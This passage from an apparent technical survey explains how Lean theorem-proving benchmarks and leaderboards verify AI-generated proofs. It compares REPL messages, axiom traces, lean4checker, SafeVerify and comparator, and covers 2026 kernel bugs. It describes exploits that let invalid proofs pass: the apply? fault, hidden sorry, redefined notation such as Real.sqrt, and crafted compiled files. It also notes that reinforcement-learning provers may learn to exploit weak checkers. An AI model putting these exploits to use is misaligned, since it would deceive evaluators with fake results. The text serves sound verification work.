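*Ineq-Comp* (2025), a benchmark of inequalities, by contrast kept an old version of Lean. It tested most provers in the environment that DeepSeek had built for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, because two of the provers descended from that model. It came close to reproducing the published miniF2F scores of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the small Kimina-Prover. The DeepSeek result is mainly a test of the benchmark's harness, since the published score came from the same environment. *Ineq-Comp* made an exception for InternLM2.5-StepProver, which it ran in the version that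 prover's developers had used. This avoids penalizing the prover for its age, but one set of results therefore combines two versions of Lean.

### Keeping an old version or upgrading

Keeping one version fixed, usually called pinning, makes new results comparable with earlier ones and prevents errors when older models use lemma names that have since changed. It also lets other people reproduce a proof later. Two mathematics papers with proofs by Axiom Math's AxiomProver show why the version must be recorded. *Four-digit Kaprekar dynamics in odd bases* (2026) used Lean 4.28.0, and *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), a month later, used Lean 4.31.0. Both warn that the proofs may not work in other versions. For the first paper, the prover's input included a file specifying the version to use.

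A pinned version also keeps its bugs. Lean 4.9.0 was almost a year old when DeepSeek published its results, and the bug that hid invalid `apply?` proofs had disappeared in version 4.13.0. In Jiang's thread, Li Xuanji regretted that DeepSeek had used such an old version and excluded incompatible problems. Auguste Poiroux thought the reason was probably practical, because DeepSeek had built its tools and training data around its own fixed copies of Mathlib and the REPL.

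Upgrading removes known faults and makes more recent problems usable, but it favours some kinds of provers over others. A model's knowledge of Mathlib stops where its training data ends, which Lu and colleagues found was before the latest Mathlib releases for every recent leading model they examined. An agent can partly make up for this by searching the current library, as Ax-Prover does. The prompts in *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, similarly give the model its compilation errors and search results, and instruct it to define any lemma that the search does not find. A model that writes a whole proof in one go, without such help, cannot discover that a name has changed.

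Whether it is unfair to count failures caused by outdated lemma names depends on the purpose of the comparison. These failures matter when choosing a prover for work in current Mathlib, but not when asking which model is better at finding proofs, because a simple table of renamed lemmas could repair many of them.

Stricter checking does not require a newer version of Lean, which reduces the trade-off between safety and stability. SafeVerify caught the invalid miniF2F proof in Lean 4.9.0, whereas upgrading to Lean 4.19.0 would have rejected dozens of valid proofs along with it. Upgrading is also not enough by itself. The proofs that Vamshi and Yang removed for depending on `sorryAx` had compiled in Lean 4.15.0, which no longer had the `apply?` fault.

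For proofs that are already public, the original version with a stricter check therefore gives the most accurate count. For comparing new provers, a recent version is better, with every prover generating its proofs in that version under the same limits. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state the intended version of Lean and Mathlib and that evaluators use versions with known faults fixed. These recommendations conflict when the intended version is old. The evaluator then has to port the problem statements to a newer version and check that their meaning has not changed.

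## What checking programs verify and where they err

Two harnesses with the same permitted axioms, Lean version and limits can still give different verdicts on a proof because their checking programs differ. The fastest programs only read Lean's messages. The strictest build the proof in isolation, recheck it with the kernel and compare the theorem with a separate copy of the problem. Both kinds also reject some valid proofs.

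### REPLs and Lean's messages

Lean's REPL has a tactic mode, which suits provers that search step by step, and a command mode, in which a harness submits a whole file and receives Lean's messages about it.

Command mode adds no check of its own, so the harness has to infer from the errors, warnings and notes whether the theorem has a proof. Leni Aniva, who works on Pantograph, said in Jiang's thread that Lean has no single message for an incorrect proof, and thought DeepSeek's engineers had missed some cases. The REPL passes on all the messages, but the VS Code editor shows at most 500. An unsuccessful `apply?` can print about 800 lines of suggestions, so a person using the editor may not see the `sorry` warning even in versions of Lean that produce it.

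Tactic mode needs a separate test for whether a proof is complete. By May 2025 the REPL's developers had fixed several faults in this mode, including one involving a theorem wrongly applied in its own proof. Auguste Poiroux then tried the mode on a false theorem whose proof had `apply?` hidden inside an auxiliary definition. The REPL reported no remaining goals but marked the proof as incomplete because it contained a metavariable, a placeholder that Lean has not yet filled.

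Aniva objected that metavariables are normal in the middle of a proof, so a harness that applied this test after every tactic would reject good steps. Poiroux replied that the REPL applies the test only when no goals remain, and that a metavariable left at that point does indicate a problem.

Pantograph provides two ways to interact with Lean. In the first, a model submits tactics for a goal that the harness has set, and Pantograph checks each tactic for `sorry`. The second processes whole files, and Aniva warned that a model with access to it could add its own axioms. The first way is safer, but it cannot directly check a finished proof that another group has published as text, because someone must first divide the text into steps.

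Tactics can also fail without raising an error. Aniva reported that `ring_nf`, which rewrites algebraic expressions, could finish normally without making any progress. A search program that relies on errors to detect failed tactics would count this as a successful step and use part of its search budget on it.

The Kimina Lean Server, which runs many REPL processes in parallel, reports separately whether a file has errors, whether the proof is valid without `sorry` and whether it is valid with `sorry`. A harness that reads the second result cannot mistake the absence of errors for a proof. However, Poiroux found that under newer versions of Lean, the ordinary REPL also reports the `sorry`. The server may therefore have caught DeepSeek's invalid Putnam proof because of its Lean version rather than more thorough checking.

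### Valid proofs lost in the interface

The best-known measurement of false rejection comes from Lean 3, the predecessor of Lean 4. In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) introduced a toolkit for connecting machine-learning programs to Lean and compared it with lean-gym, an earlier interface from OpenAI. They found that lean-gym rejected 21.1% of correct proofs, while LeanDojo rejected 1.4%.

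An error rate of 21.1% could make a prover look much weaker than it is. Suppose a prover finds one valid proof for each of 122 problems in the test half of miniF2F, and the errors are spread evenly. About 96 of these proofs would pass in lean-gym and about 120 in LeanDojo, so the same prover's score would differ by almost ten percentage points. These error rates are for software from 2023 and do not measure how often current Lean 4 interfaces err.

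If the interface fails on a particular tactic, more attempts may produce a proof that avoids it, but every attempt will fail if the interface cannot set up the theorem correctly. During training, the model receives no reward for correct proofs that the interface rejects, so it may learn to avoid the methods those proofs use.

### Tracing axioms

An axiom trace starts from a theorem's name. Lean looks up the proof term, follows every definition and theorem the term refers to, and collects the axioms it reaches. This takes little compute because Lean reads the terms without rechecking them.

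The result is therefore only as reliable as the environment. Mario Carneiro argued in Rute's thread *A better Lean checker* (2025) that the trace is correct if the kernel could have built the environment, but can behave strangely if something else has corrupted it. The fault in Lean 4.19 that produced an empty list of axioms was of this kind, and Lean's developers fixed it in change 8214. Thomas Zhu wanted a firmer guarantee that if a trace lists certain axioms for a theorem, it is possible to prove, without any axioms, that those axioms imply the theorem.

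Many harnesses combine a trace with simpler tests. The harness Hatfield (2026) described for a collection of 297 problems treats Lean's warnings as errors, bans 19 words including `sorry` and `native_decide`, and runs `#print axioms`. In response, Johan Commelin asked whether Hatfield knew about comparator, which Commelin called the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. Combining a trace with simpler tests catches most unfinished proofs, but it does not rerun the kernel or confirm that the theorem still has the meaning intended for the benchmark.

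### Kernel replay with lean4checker

The replay tool lean4checker reads a build's compiled `.olean` files and reports an error if the kernel rejects any declaration in them. With the `--fresh` option, it also rechecks the imported libraries.

Replay catches theorems that entered the environment without a kernel check, which an axiom trace can miss. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, replay also catches bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's state, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel.

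Replay does not check whether the file contains the right theorem. Carneiro pointed out that a compiled file can pass because it is empty, which is how the `apply?` proofs passed. The replay program also has no list of permitted axioms, so it accepts a theorem that depends on `sorryAx`.

The compiled files are another weakness because Lean loads them straight into memory and follows the pointers inside them. An attacker could therefore craft a damaged file that interferes with the checker. The build also runs any code in the submission before lean4checker starts. If that code has altered the Lean installation, later checks on the same machine are unreliable.

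Replay could also reject proofs that a group had chosen to allow. In May 2025, Oleg Murk found that SafeVerify, which uses the same replay method, rejected a `native_decide` proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because the kernel could not find an auxiliary declaration. Adding the compiler axiom to SafeVerify's allowlist would not have fixed this error. A group that permitted compiled code therefore had to exclude such proofs from replay or replace each use of the tactic.

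### Comparing statements as terms

To confirm that a submission proves the right theorem, a harness could search the file for the exact text of the benchmark's statement. A public example from Jiang's thread shows why this is unsafe. David Xu wrote a short file that defines a new piece of syntax, spelled `Real.sqrt`, and makes it stand for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The file then states and proves this:

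```lean
example : 2 = Real.sqrt 2 := by
  rfl
```

The text reads as a claim that 2 is its own square root, but Lean's elaborator applies the new syntax and produces `2 = id 2`, where `id` is the identity function. That statement is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it.

GasStationManager tested the example with SafeVerify. He compiled a reference file in which `Real.sqrt` had its usual meaning and compared it with the submission. SafeVerify reported that the theorem "does not have the same type as the requirement". It also found that the submitted proof used no axioms, so an axiom trace would not have flagged it.

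GasStationManager thought lean4checker was designed to detect exploits like this, but the comparison with the reference exposed this one instead. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute described a related manipulation that changes the meaning of an arithmetic operator. It passes the build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and Lean still displays the theorem in the familiar notation. Other manipulations in this class change a command, or a definition that the statement uses.

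A checked term records which function the elaborator chose, so it avoids the ambiguity in the statement's text. The checker must also compare the definitions behind the names, since two files can use the same name for different functions. Comparing terms also prevents some false rejections, because an extra space or pair of brackets changes a statement's text but usually leaves its term the same.

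If a harness inserts the model's proof script below its own copy of the statement, the model cannot write anything above the statement. But many provers now write lemmas first, and some benchmark problems require a new definition. In both cases the model can add text before the theorem, so the checker must compare terms.

### The autograder and SafeVerify

Rob Lewis wrote his autograder for student homework on Gradescope, a website for marking assignments. The autograder takes a reference file and a submission, looks for the required theorem, and checks its statement and axioms. The version for Lean 4.9.0 that caught the `apply?` fault was a quick adaptation with hard-coded file paths, and Kim Morrison advised people not to use it for anything else. Morrison guessed that checking all of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs with it would take an afternoon.

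SafeVerify compares two compiled files. The target contains the statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the submission contains the finished work. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the program's page in Lean's package index, describes these steps:

1. SafeVerify replays the declarations in both files through the kernel.
2. For each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type.
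3. It checks that completed definitions in the target have the same content in the submission.
4. It traces the axioms in the replayed submission and permits only the three standard ones.

Tracing the axioms after the replay avoids the corrupted environments that worried Carneiro. SafeVerify also gives a reason for each rejection, such as a missing declaration, a different type or a forbidden axiom. A harness can save these reasons, which makes it easier to separate invalid proofs from technical failures.

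SafeVerify replays only the submitted file, not the files it imports. Carneiro reviewed the code and thought it looked good, but noticed that a submission could import a second file with unchecked declarations. Rute (2025) still described this gap in September. The gap is harmless if every submission is a single file that imports only Mathlib, which was the case GasStationManager had in mind.

Another gap arises in problems that ask for an answer, because SafeVerify lets a submission replace any definition that depends on `sorry`. If a completed function *g* calls an unfinished function *f*, *g* also depends on `sorry`, so the submission can rewrite both. The benchmark's author has to arrange the file differently to protect *g*.

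The target file must also come from a trusted source. When GasStationManager checked DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, he followed Zhu's suggestion and created each target by removing the proof from DeepSeek's own file. He acknowledged that this is not the safest practice, because a change of notation above the theorem would appear in both files, so the comparison would still succeed. His results therefore show that the accepted proofs were complete, but they do not independently confirm that DeepSeek left the benchmark's statements unchanged.

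### How comparator works

The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built comparator as an official judge for proofs from untrusted sources. An evaluator supplies a trusted "challenge" file with the statement and an untrusted "solution" file, along with the theorem names and a list of permitted axioms. The example configuration in Reservoir's *Comparator* permits only the standard axioms, but evaluators can change the list.

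The program then works as follows:

1. It builds the challenge and the solution inside landrun, a Linux sandbox that restricts where a program can write.
2. A separate program, lean4export, converts each compiled result into a plain list of declarations, also inside the sandbox.
3. Comparator checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both lists.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
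5. It sends the solution's declarations through Lean's kernel.

The export step protects the judge from damaged compiled files. Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, explained in Rute's thread *FRO's new verifier* (2025) that such a file could at worst take over the export program, which can only send declarations to comparator. The file could not make comparator itself print an acceptance message. Unlike SafeVerify, comparator also replays declarations from any extra files that the solution imports.

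If all the checks succeed, the solution proves the statement in the challenge using only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts the proof. This guarantee holds only if the challenge and its imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works and the kernel is correct. It also requires that the evaluator has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge.

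When Böving first described Comparator in October 2025, a solution could in principle alter a basic definition that the challenge did not use. The current version always compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially. It also accepts problems that ask for an answer, which the first version did not.

When a problem requires an answer as well as a proof, comparator cannot judge whether the answer is acceptable. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by requiring a proposition equivalent to it. A solution could supply the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. This would pass every formal check, so a person or another program has to inspect the answer.

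The table compares how the main designs handle different classes of problem. The first column applies to a harness that reads only the messages about the target theorem.

| Problem | Lean's messages | Axiom trace | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in a cited lemma | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Theorem absent from the environment | Missed if Lean prints no error | Caught if an unknown name counts as failure | Missed | Caught | Caught |
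| Theorem inserted without a kernel check | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Statement with a changed meaning | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Unchecked declaration in an extra imported file | Missed | Missed | Caught with `--fresh` | Missed | Caught |
| Harmful code that runs during the build | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained | Contained if the sandbox works |

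### Comparator and the `apply?` fault

Comparator looks up each required theorem by name in the compiled solution and cannot accept one that is missing. It would therefore reject a proof affected by the `apply?` fault, which prevented Lean from adding the theorem to the environment. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator as an important step towards trustworthy evaluation, but they say that it does not address this fault because the fault "operated below the tactic layer", which conflicts with how comparator works.

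Before comparator's release, Rute had asked Böving about a list of known exploits that included this type of failure. Böving replied in Rute's thread that comparator works from the compiled files, "so if something is not in there we also don't believe it". The results from SafeVerify and the autograder support him, since both programs look for the required theorem and rejected the miniF2F proof in Lean 4.9.0.

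Ammanamanchi and colleagues would be right to make a narrower claim, that a prover trained with a harness that relies on Lean's messages could still learn to exploit a fault like this one. Comparator does not correct those messages, so this could happen even if comparator rejected the proofs in the final evaluation.

### Valid proofs that strict programs reject

Comparator requires the two statements to match symbol for symbol after Lean elaborates them. Joseph Myers pointed out in the same thread that the match can fail for harmless reasons. If a solution imports an additional part of Mathlib, Lean may find the meaning of an operator such as `+` by a different route. The new statement is equal to the original by definition, but its term looks different, so comparator rejects it.

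Carneiro had earlier suggested a more tolerant method, in which the benchmark stores its statement as a named proposition and the kernel checks whether the submitted theorem has that proposition as its type. The kernel treats expressions as the same if they are equal by definition, so it would accept Myers's harmless case. Carneiro conceded that the method handles universe levels badly, and Rute thought it would be awkward for problems that also ask for a definition. Strict matching has an advantage when the answer must take an exact form, such as a particular number.

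Installation problems can also look like failed proofs. When Hanson (2026) ran comparator on a small example, it stopped with an "incompatible header" error while reading the trusted challenge file, before checking any proof. He suspected that his project and comparator used different versions of Lean. According to another project's instructions on Reservoir, landrun releases up to version 0.1.15 lack fixes that comparator needs. A harness that records every unsuccessful run as a failed proof would lower the prover's score in these cases.

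Before Lean 4.33.0, the kernel could accept a proof on one machine and reject it on another, because the depth of calculation it could handle depended on the computer's stack. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), `maxRecDepth` now sets this limit, so the result should be the same on every machine, although some deep proofs may need a higher setting after the upgrade.

### Speed and strictness

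Böving timed comparator on a recent proof of an Erdős problem. The check took about 20 seconds on one core of a fast desktop processor, with Mathlib already compiled. Most of that time was spent on the isolated builds and exports. The logic that compares statements and axioms is only 176 lines long.

Twenty seconds per proof is acceptable for a final result. At that speed, one core would need about 81 minutes to check one proof for each of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F. But a single round of training may produce thousands of proofs. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors stand idle while the checker works through each batch. Böving guessed that a training harness would need an answer within about a second.

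A faster version could treat theorems from a trusted copy of Mathlib as temporary axioms and recheck only the new material. Böving was reluctant to add this to the official tool because "passed comparator" would then have more than one meaning. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so that a flaw in it would not damage confidence in the full check.

To check proofs at scale, Axiom Math made the opposite choice for its AXLE service and assumed that the Lean environment behaves correctly, according to Axiom's *verify proof*. The documentation warns that a creative adversary could exploit this assumption, and recommends slower tools that run proofs in isolation for untrusted code.

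A group can use both kinds of program by training with a fast checker and sending the proofs it accepts to a strict one. Rute argued that any disagreement between the two would reveal either a bug or an exploit that the model had learned. GasStationManager, in the discussion of Rute's list of tasks for DeepSeek, advised laboratories to use the safest possible check during training as well. He accepted that this would slow training, but thought it better than trying to correct a model after using most of the computing budget.

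### Independent kernels and the bugs of 2026

All the replay tools described so far rely on Lean's official kernel unless the evaluator adds another. If that kernel has a bug, running the same proof through it twice gives the same wrong answer. An independent kernel, written by other people in another programming language, is less likely to contain the same bug.

Comparator can run nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, in addition to Lean's official kernel. Lean's guide to validating proofs still describes comparator as limited to the official kernel, but comparator's own documentation includes the nanoda option. With nanoda enabled, a proof must pass both kernels, so an accepted proof is sound if either kernel is correct. However, nanoda is another program to install and another possible source of false rejections.

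An overview from Lean (2026) also mentions the kernels lean4lean and nanobruijn. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests competing kernels, lists others written in languages including Haskell, C# and TeX. An alternative kernel need not be slower than the official one. In the Arena's table, nanoda took 16.0 minutes and used 5.9 GB of memory, while the official kernel in Lean 4.35.0 took 33.7 minutes and used 9.9 GB. However, some kernels are less independent than others. According to the Arena's page on lean4lean, its programmers derived it directly from the official kernel, so the two probably share some bugs.

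Two bugs in July 2026 showed which kinds of isolation help. The first let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the submission's code in a separate process, so the bug did not affect it. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026).

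The second was the bug in nested inductive types that Ramana Kumar discovered. This time the fault was in how the kernel handled the declarations themselves, so exporting them did not remove it. According to the notes for version 4.32.2, released on 28 July, an attacker could exploit the bug even through comparator (Lean, 2026). The official kernel had failed to check certain type parameters, but nanoda did not have this bug.

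Running nanoda as well would therefore have stopped a simple version of the attack. Kumar then showed that a single proof could exploit the official kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, so that both kernels accepted it. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had recently fixed it. Lean's developers now advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both kernels.

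A review of the kernel followed. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list fixes for five definite soundness problems, including the two from July, and one possible problem. According to Lean, two of the five definite problems affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel. One was Kumar's bug, and the other involved universe levels that the kernel failed to recognize as the level of propositions.

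These bugs matter more for prizes and famous conjectures than for ordinary benchmark scores, because exploiting them requires unusual constructions that competition proofs rarely need. A prover trained by reinforcement learning could still come across such a construction. If an evaluator has kept the exported declarations, a corrected kernel that reads the same format can recheck them without rerunning the original proof script, which may no longer compile.

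## The rules that recent systems and leaderboards apply

Developers and leaderboards differ in their acceptance rules and in how much detail they publish about them. Some provide a command that repeats the whole check, while others give little more than a total. Missing details stop outsiders from checking a score, but they are not evidence that the score is inflated.

### What developers disclose

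Axiom Math has published an unusually complete record for its prover, AxiomProver. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* is a public repository with Lean proofs of all 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam Competition. It specifies the Lean version, links to an exact revision of SafeVerify and gives one command that compiles and checks every proof. GasStationManager, who developed SafeVerify, is also one of AxiomProver's two lead developers, but this matters little for the result because anyone can read and run the checking program.

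Logical Intelligence's report on Aleph's 672 PutnamBench solutions details the time, cost and length of the proofs. It also gives the number of times Aleph called Lean, which averaged 2,538 per problem and reached 37,061. It does not give the Lean version, the permitted axioms or the program that checked the proofs.

The table compares these two results with the rules of two leaderboards, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) and the Lean project's lean-eval, described in LeanEval's *Lean Eval*. "Not stated" means these pages do not give the condition.

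| Condition | AxiomProver, Putnam 2025 | Aleph, PutnamBench | ProofBench | lean-eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean version | 4.21.0 | Not stated | 4.25.2, or 4.28 for Aristotle | 4.35.0 or 4.36.0-rc2 |
| Mathlib version | Not stated | Not stated | One fixed revision, and another for Aristotle | One fixed revision per Lean version |
| Permitted axioms | Standard axioms, SafeVerify's default | Not stated | No added axioms, but compiler axioms allowed | Not stated |
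| `native_decide` | Rejected by default | Not stated | Accepted | Not stated |
| Checking program | SafeVerify | Not stated | Lean and `#print axioms` | comparator, with Lean's kernel and nanoda |
| Limits on the prover | Not stated | $100 to $1,000 per problem, then $500 more for the last few | 40 turns for language models | Not stated |
| Public proofs | All 12 | Not stated | A few examples | Participant's choice, if the source is private |

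In lean-eval, participants cannot change comparator's list of permitted axioms. If that list contains only ordinary axiom names, it excludes `native_decide`, because both supported versions of Lean are later than 4.29.

Outsiders have prepared tools for rechecking the proofs of two older provers. Reservoir lists a version of SafeVerify in Lean 4.15.0 for Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions and another in Lean 4.14.0 for the solutions ByteDance published for Seed-Prover, including those for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who rechecks Kimina-Prover's proofs must decide how to treat the eleven that use `native_decide`. The example proofs in *Seed-Prover* (2025) end with `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms they depend on, but they do not show how ByteDance's harness used the output. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers have also released proof files that others can check under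 a different rule.

Some acceptance rules include a language model. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes AxProverBase, an open-source agent whose harness rejects proofs that contain `sorry`, an added axiom or a suggestion tactic such as `apply?`. A language model then reviews each remaining proof to confirm that the theorem has not changed and to look for tricks that the other checks missed. The reviewer can only reject proofs that passed the earlier checks, so adding it cannot cause false acceptances, but it can cause false rejections. Its verdict may also vary between runs. Comparing the statements as terms, as SafeVerify and comparator do, would give the same verdict every time.

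### How PutnamBench admits a result

George Tsoukalas and colleagues maintain the PutnamBench leaderboard and accept results that come with a paper or preprint describing the general method. In a 2024 version of their instructions, they asked developers to contact Tsoukalas privately and not to post proofs publicly as confirmation, because they wanted to keep the proofs out of training data. SafeVerify has checked some submissions, according to Reservoir, and Tsoukalas used it on DeepSeek's 49 proofs. Neither the project page nor the 2024 instructions requires a particular checking program or Lean version.

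The requirement for a paper seems flexible. When Aleph led the leaderboard, Requena and colleagues found no public paper or technical report that described its architecture in detail. Logical Intelligence sent all of Aleph's results to PutnamBench for verification on 25 August 2026 and published the score the same day.

Developers can also run SafeVerify before they submit anything. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reports a test of several simple recipes for prompting AI agents, using SafeVerify to check the proofs. The best recipe solved 213 PutnamBench problems, and all the recipes together solved 220. Either number can be correct, but a leaderboard's maintainers have to decide whether an entry may combine several setups.

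PutnamBench's statements also change after provers have attempted them. In its report on the August run, Logical Intelligence says Aleph found errors in 28 of the formal statements by comparing them with the original English problems. The company's staff checked the proposed corrections, and the PutnamBench authors accepted all 28. Such errors may have lowered some earlier provers' scores or raised them, as with two of DeepSeek's problems.

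To correct old scores, someone would have to recheck the affected proofs and rerun the old provers on statements that had been unprovable. The project page and the 2024 instructions do not specify whether the maintainers do this for entries already on the leaderboard.

### How lean-eval admits a result

The Lean project's leaderboard collects hard theorems that mathematicians have already proved on paper, and outside participants submit Lean proofs of them. The project runs the check itself. According to LeanEval's *Submit*, an entry goes through these steps:

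1. The participant selects one problem, identifies an exact version of the source files and names the model or system that produced the proof.
2. LeanEval stores an encrypted copy of the submission.
3. It copies only the participant's proof files into a clean workspace. It ignores any changes to the official statement or the build settings.
4. It runs comparator and records the result if comparator accepts the proof.

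The test requires both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept the proof. The saved record identifies the Lean version and the exact benchmark version, so someone with the source files can repeat the check.

leanprover's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026) calls successes "sticky", meaning that the system never modifies or removes them, even if the same person later submits a proof that fails. This policy dates from April 2026, and the checking software has changed since. In April, leanprover's *lean-eval* used a separately installed comparator and an export program for a release candidate of Lean 4.30.0. By November, LeanEval was using the comparator included with Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0-rc2. Entries from before August 2026 also predate the fixes for that summer's kernel bugs. The project could recheck its archived submissions with the corrected kernels, but under the April policy a failure would not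 remove the entry.

The two supported versions create another small uncertainty. LeanEval confirms that every problem statement compiles in both, but does not check whether each statement has the same meaning in both after elaboration. If a Mathlib definition changed between the versions, two participants could prove slightly different theorems and receive credit for the same problem.

Lean-eval's strict check makes the solutions credible, but the ranking is not a controlled comparison of provers. Participants choose which problems to attempt and enter the system's name as free text. They may describe how they produced a proof, but the record has no separate fields for cost, number of attempts or human help. Seed Prover led the ranking in June 2026 with 45 solutions, and Axiom Prover led it in November with 264. The set of problems also grows over time, so the difference between these totals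 does not measure how much better one prover is than the other.

Lean notes that the person who selected many of the benchmark's problems usually dropped a problem if a single query to Aristotle could solve it. This keeps out easy problems, but it puts Aristotle at a disadvantage by removing problems it would have solved.

### How ProofBench admits a result

ProofBench contains 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. Vals AI runs the provers and checks their proofs itself. Language models work in its harness, where they can search Mathlib and run Lean code but cannot use the internet. They have 40 turns per problem and must submit a final proof with a special command. Nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submits passes, but it scores only 16% because it usually runs out of turns before submitting. Its score is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

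Two specialized provers work under other conditions, as the table shows.

| Condition | Language models | Aristotle | AlephProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean version | 4.25.2 | 4.28 | 4.25.2 |
| Harness | Vals AI's | Harmonic's | Logical Intelligence's |
| Web search | No | Yes | No |
| Separate lemmas in the submission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit per problem | 40 turns | Not stated | $500 and 24 hours |
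| Runs | One | One | Two, with the second reported |

The independent check changed one of these results. In its first run, with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, AlephProver reported proving all 100 theorems. Vals AI found a hole in one proof and scored the run at 99. Logical Intelligence then said it had intended higher limits, and the second run scored 100. The remaining proof cost $113 and took 69 minutes, so the original cost limit had prevented it. Vals AI had also tried that problem three more times at the lower limits, and each attempt failed in the same way, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

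Vals AI has also changed its rule on `native_decide`. It first rejected proofs that used the tactic because they rely on Lean's compiler, but later decided to accept them because its instructions prohibited only new axioms and `native_decide` did not add any. The change affected seven models, which Vals AI does not name, on one problem each, or one percentage point per model. Four systems score 100% and another four score 99%, so one point can decide whether a model shares first place.

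Vals AI's stated reason for accepting `native_decide` holds only for Lean versions before 4.29. After an upgrade to 4.29 or later, the tactic would conflict with the same instructions unless Vals AI made an explicit exception.

Vals AI gives the benchmark a new version number when it changes. The current scores are for version 1.1, and Vals AI warns that earlier scores are not comparable. It does not promise to recheck stored proofs whenever the rule changes, although it did work out which scores the `native_decide` decision affected.

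### Three pairs of scores

**Kimi K3 and Aristotle on ProofBench.** Kimi K3, a general language model, scores 87%, and Aristotle scores 86%. They attempted the same private problems, but with different harnesses and different versions of Lean and Mathlib. Aristotle could also search the web and put lemmas before the main theorem. Vals AI found that Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it did not search the web, so it solved 46 of the 60 on which it did. Nobody can tell how many of those 46 it would have solved without the web. The one-problem difference between the scores is also too small to rank the two systems. Epoch AI, which republishes the ProofBench scores, keeps Aristotle's result in its data but leaves it off its chart.

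The ability to write separate lemmas may matter less than it seems. Aristotle developed about 450 lines of supporting theory before proving one theorem in algebraic geometry. Vals AI's notes still describe this problem as unsolved by any language model, but three Claude models now score 100%, so they must have proved it without separate lemmas.

**AxiomProver and Seed-Prover 1.5 on the 2025 Putnam Competition.** AxiomProver solved all 12 problems. Zheng (2025), in *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, announced that ByteDance's prover solved 11 within nine hours. The two systems had different deadlines. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), AxiomProver had solved eight problems when the competition ended, and Axiom Math adds that it solved the other four over the following days. Axiom does not report how many AxiomProver had solved after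 nine hours, so it could have finished ahead of or behind Seed-Prover under the same time limit.

The times that Axiom Math lists for individual problems do not settle this. One is 354 minutes for problem B5, which AxiomProver solved before the competition ended, even though each half of the competition lasts three hours. That figure may be the total for work done in parallel. The formal statements may also have differed, since Axiom does not explain in either account who translated the problems into Lean.

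**Aleph and Seed-Prover 1.5 on PutnamBench.** Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, which collects published results, lists 580 solutions (87.9%) for Seed-Prover 1.5 in December 2025. That percentage is consistent with a benchmark of 660 problems. Aleph solved 672 problems in August 2026 on a larger version with corrected statements.

These changes cannot explain the whole lead of 92 problems. Twelve problems were new, and Aleph's August report mentions 28 corrections. Logical Intelligence mentioned 15 corrections in an earlier announcement, when Aleph had solved 668 problems. If no other statements changed, Aleph would still lead by 37 even if the two sets of corrections do not overlap and Seed-Prover 1.5 would have solved every new or corrected problem.

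The remaining lead may come from a better prover, a larger budget or a different acceptance rule. The budgets are difficult to compare because Logical Intelligence reports its budget in dollars, while Wizwand lists Seed-Prover 1.5's in terms of Nvidia H20 processors and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof's in terms of Google TPU chips. A larger budget can raise a prover's score substantially. Requena and colleagues report that Hilbert solves about 45.9% of PutnamBench with one attempt per problem and 70% with 1,840.

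After Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench in 2024, Jason Rute recommended plotting the number of solved problems against the time used. His own experiments had shown that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of time. Unlike a single score, such a plot would let readers compare two provers at the same budget.

### Releasing or withholding proofs

To repeat a check, an outsider needs:

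- the proof files and the exact benchmark statements
- the versions of Lean and Mathlib
- the checking program, its version and its list of permitted axioms
- any limits on time and memory

With this information, an outsider can confirm that the proofs are valid under the stated rule, even if the model is private. To confirm how many attempts the model made, what they cost or whether it had help, the outsider would also need records of the whole run, including failed attempts.

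The main reason for withholding proofs is to protect the benchmark. If PutnamBench solutions are public, they can enter the training data of later models, which may then score well by reproducing memorized proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that such direct contamination was impossible at first because nobody had written formal proofs of the problems. Aleph's proofs average 924 lines, so publishing all 672 would make about 620,000 lines of solutions public. Releasing proofs from a recent competition carries a similar risk because Tsoukalas planned to add problems from later years to PutnamBench.

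A developer may also withhold proofs for commercial or legal reasons. Competitors could train models on the proofs, and the proofs may reveal something about how the prover works. LeanEval tells participants to schedule files for release only if they have the authority to license them. For a private benchmark such as ProofBench, publishing a complete proof would usually also reveal the problem.

When solutions are withheld, mistakes can remain unresolved, as with the eleven unreleased PutnamBench solutions by DeepSeek's small model. Sending proofs privately to the benchmark's maintainers reduces this problem without making the solutions public, but everyone else then has to trust the maintainers' check.

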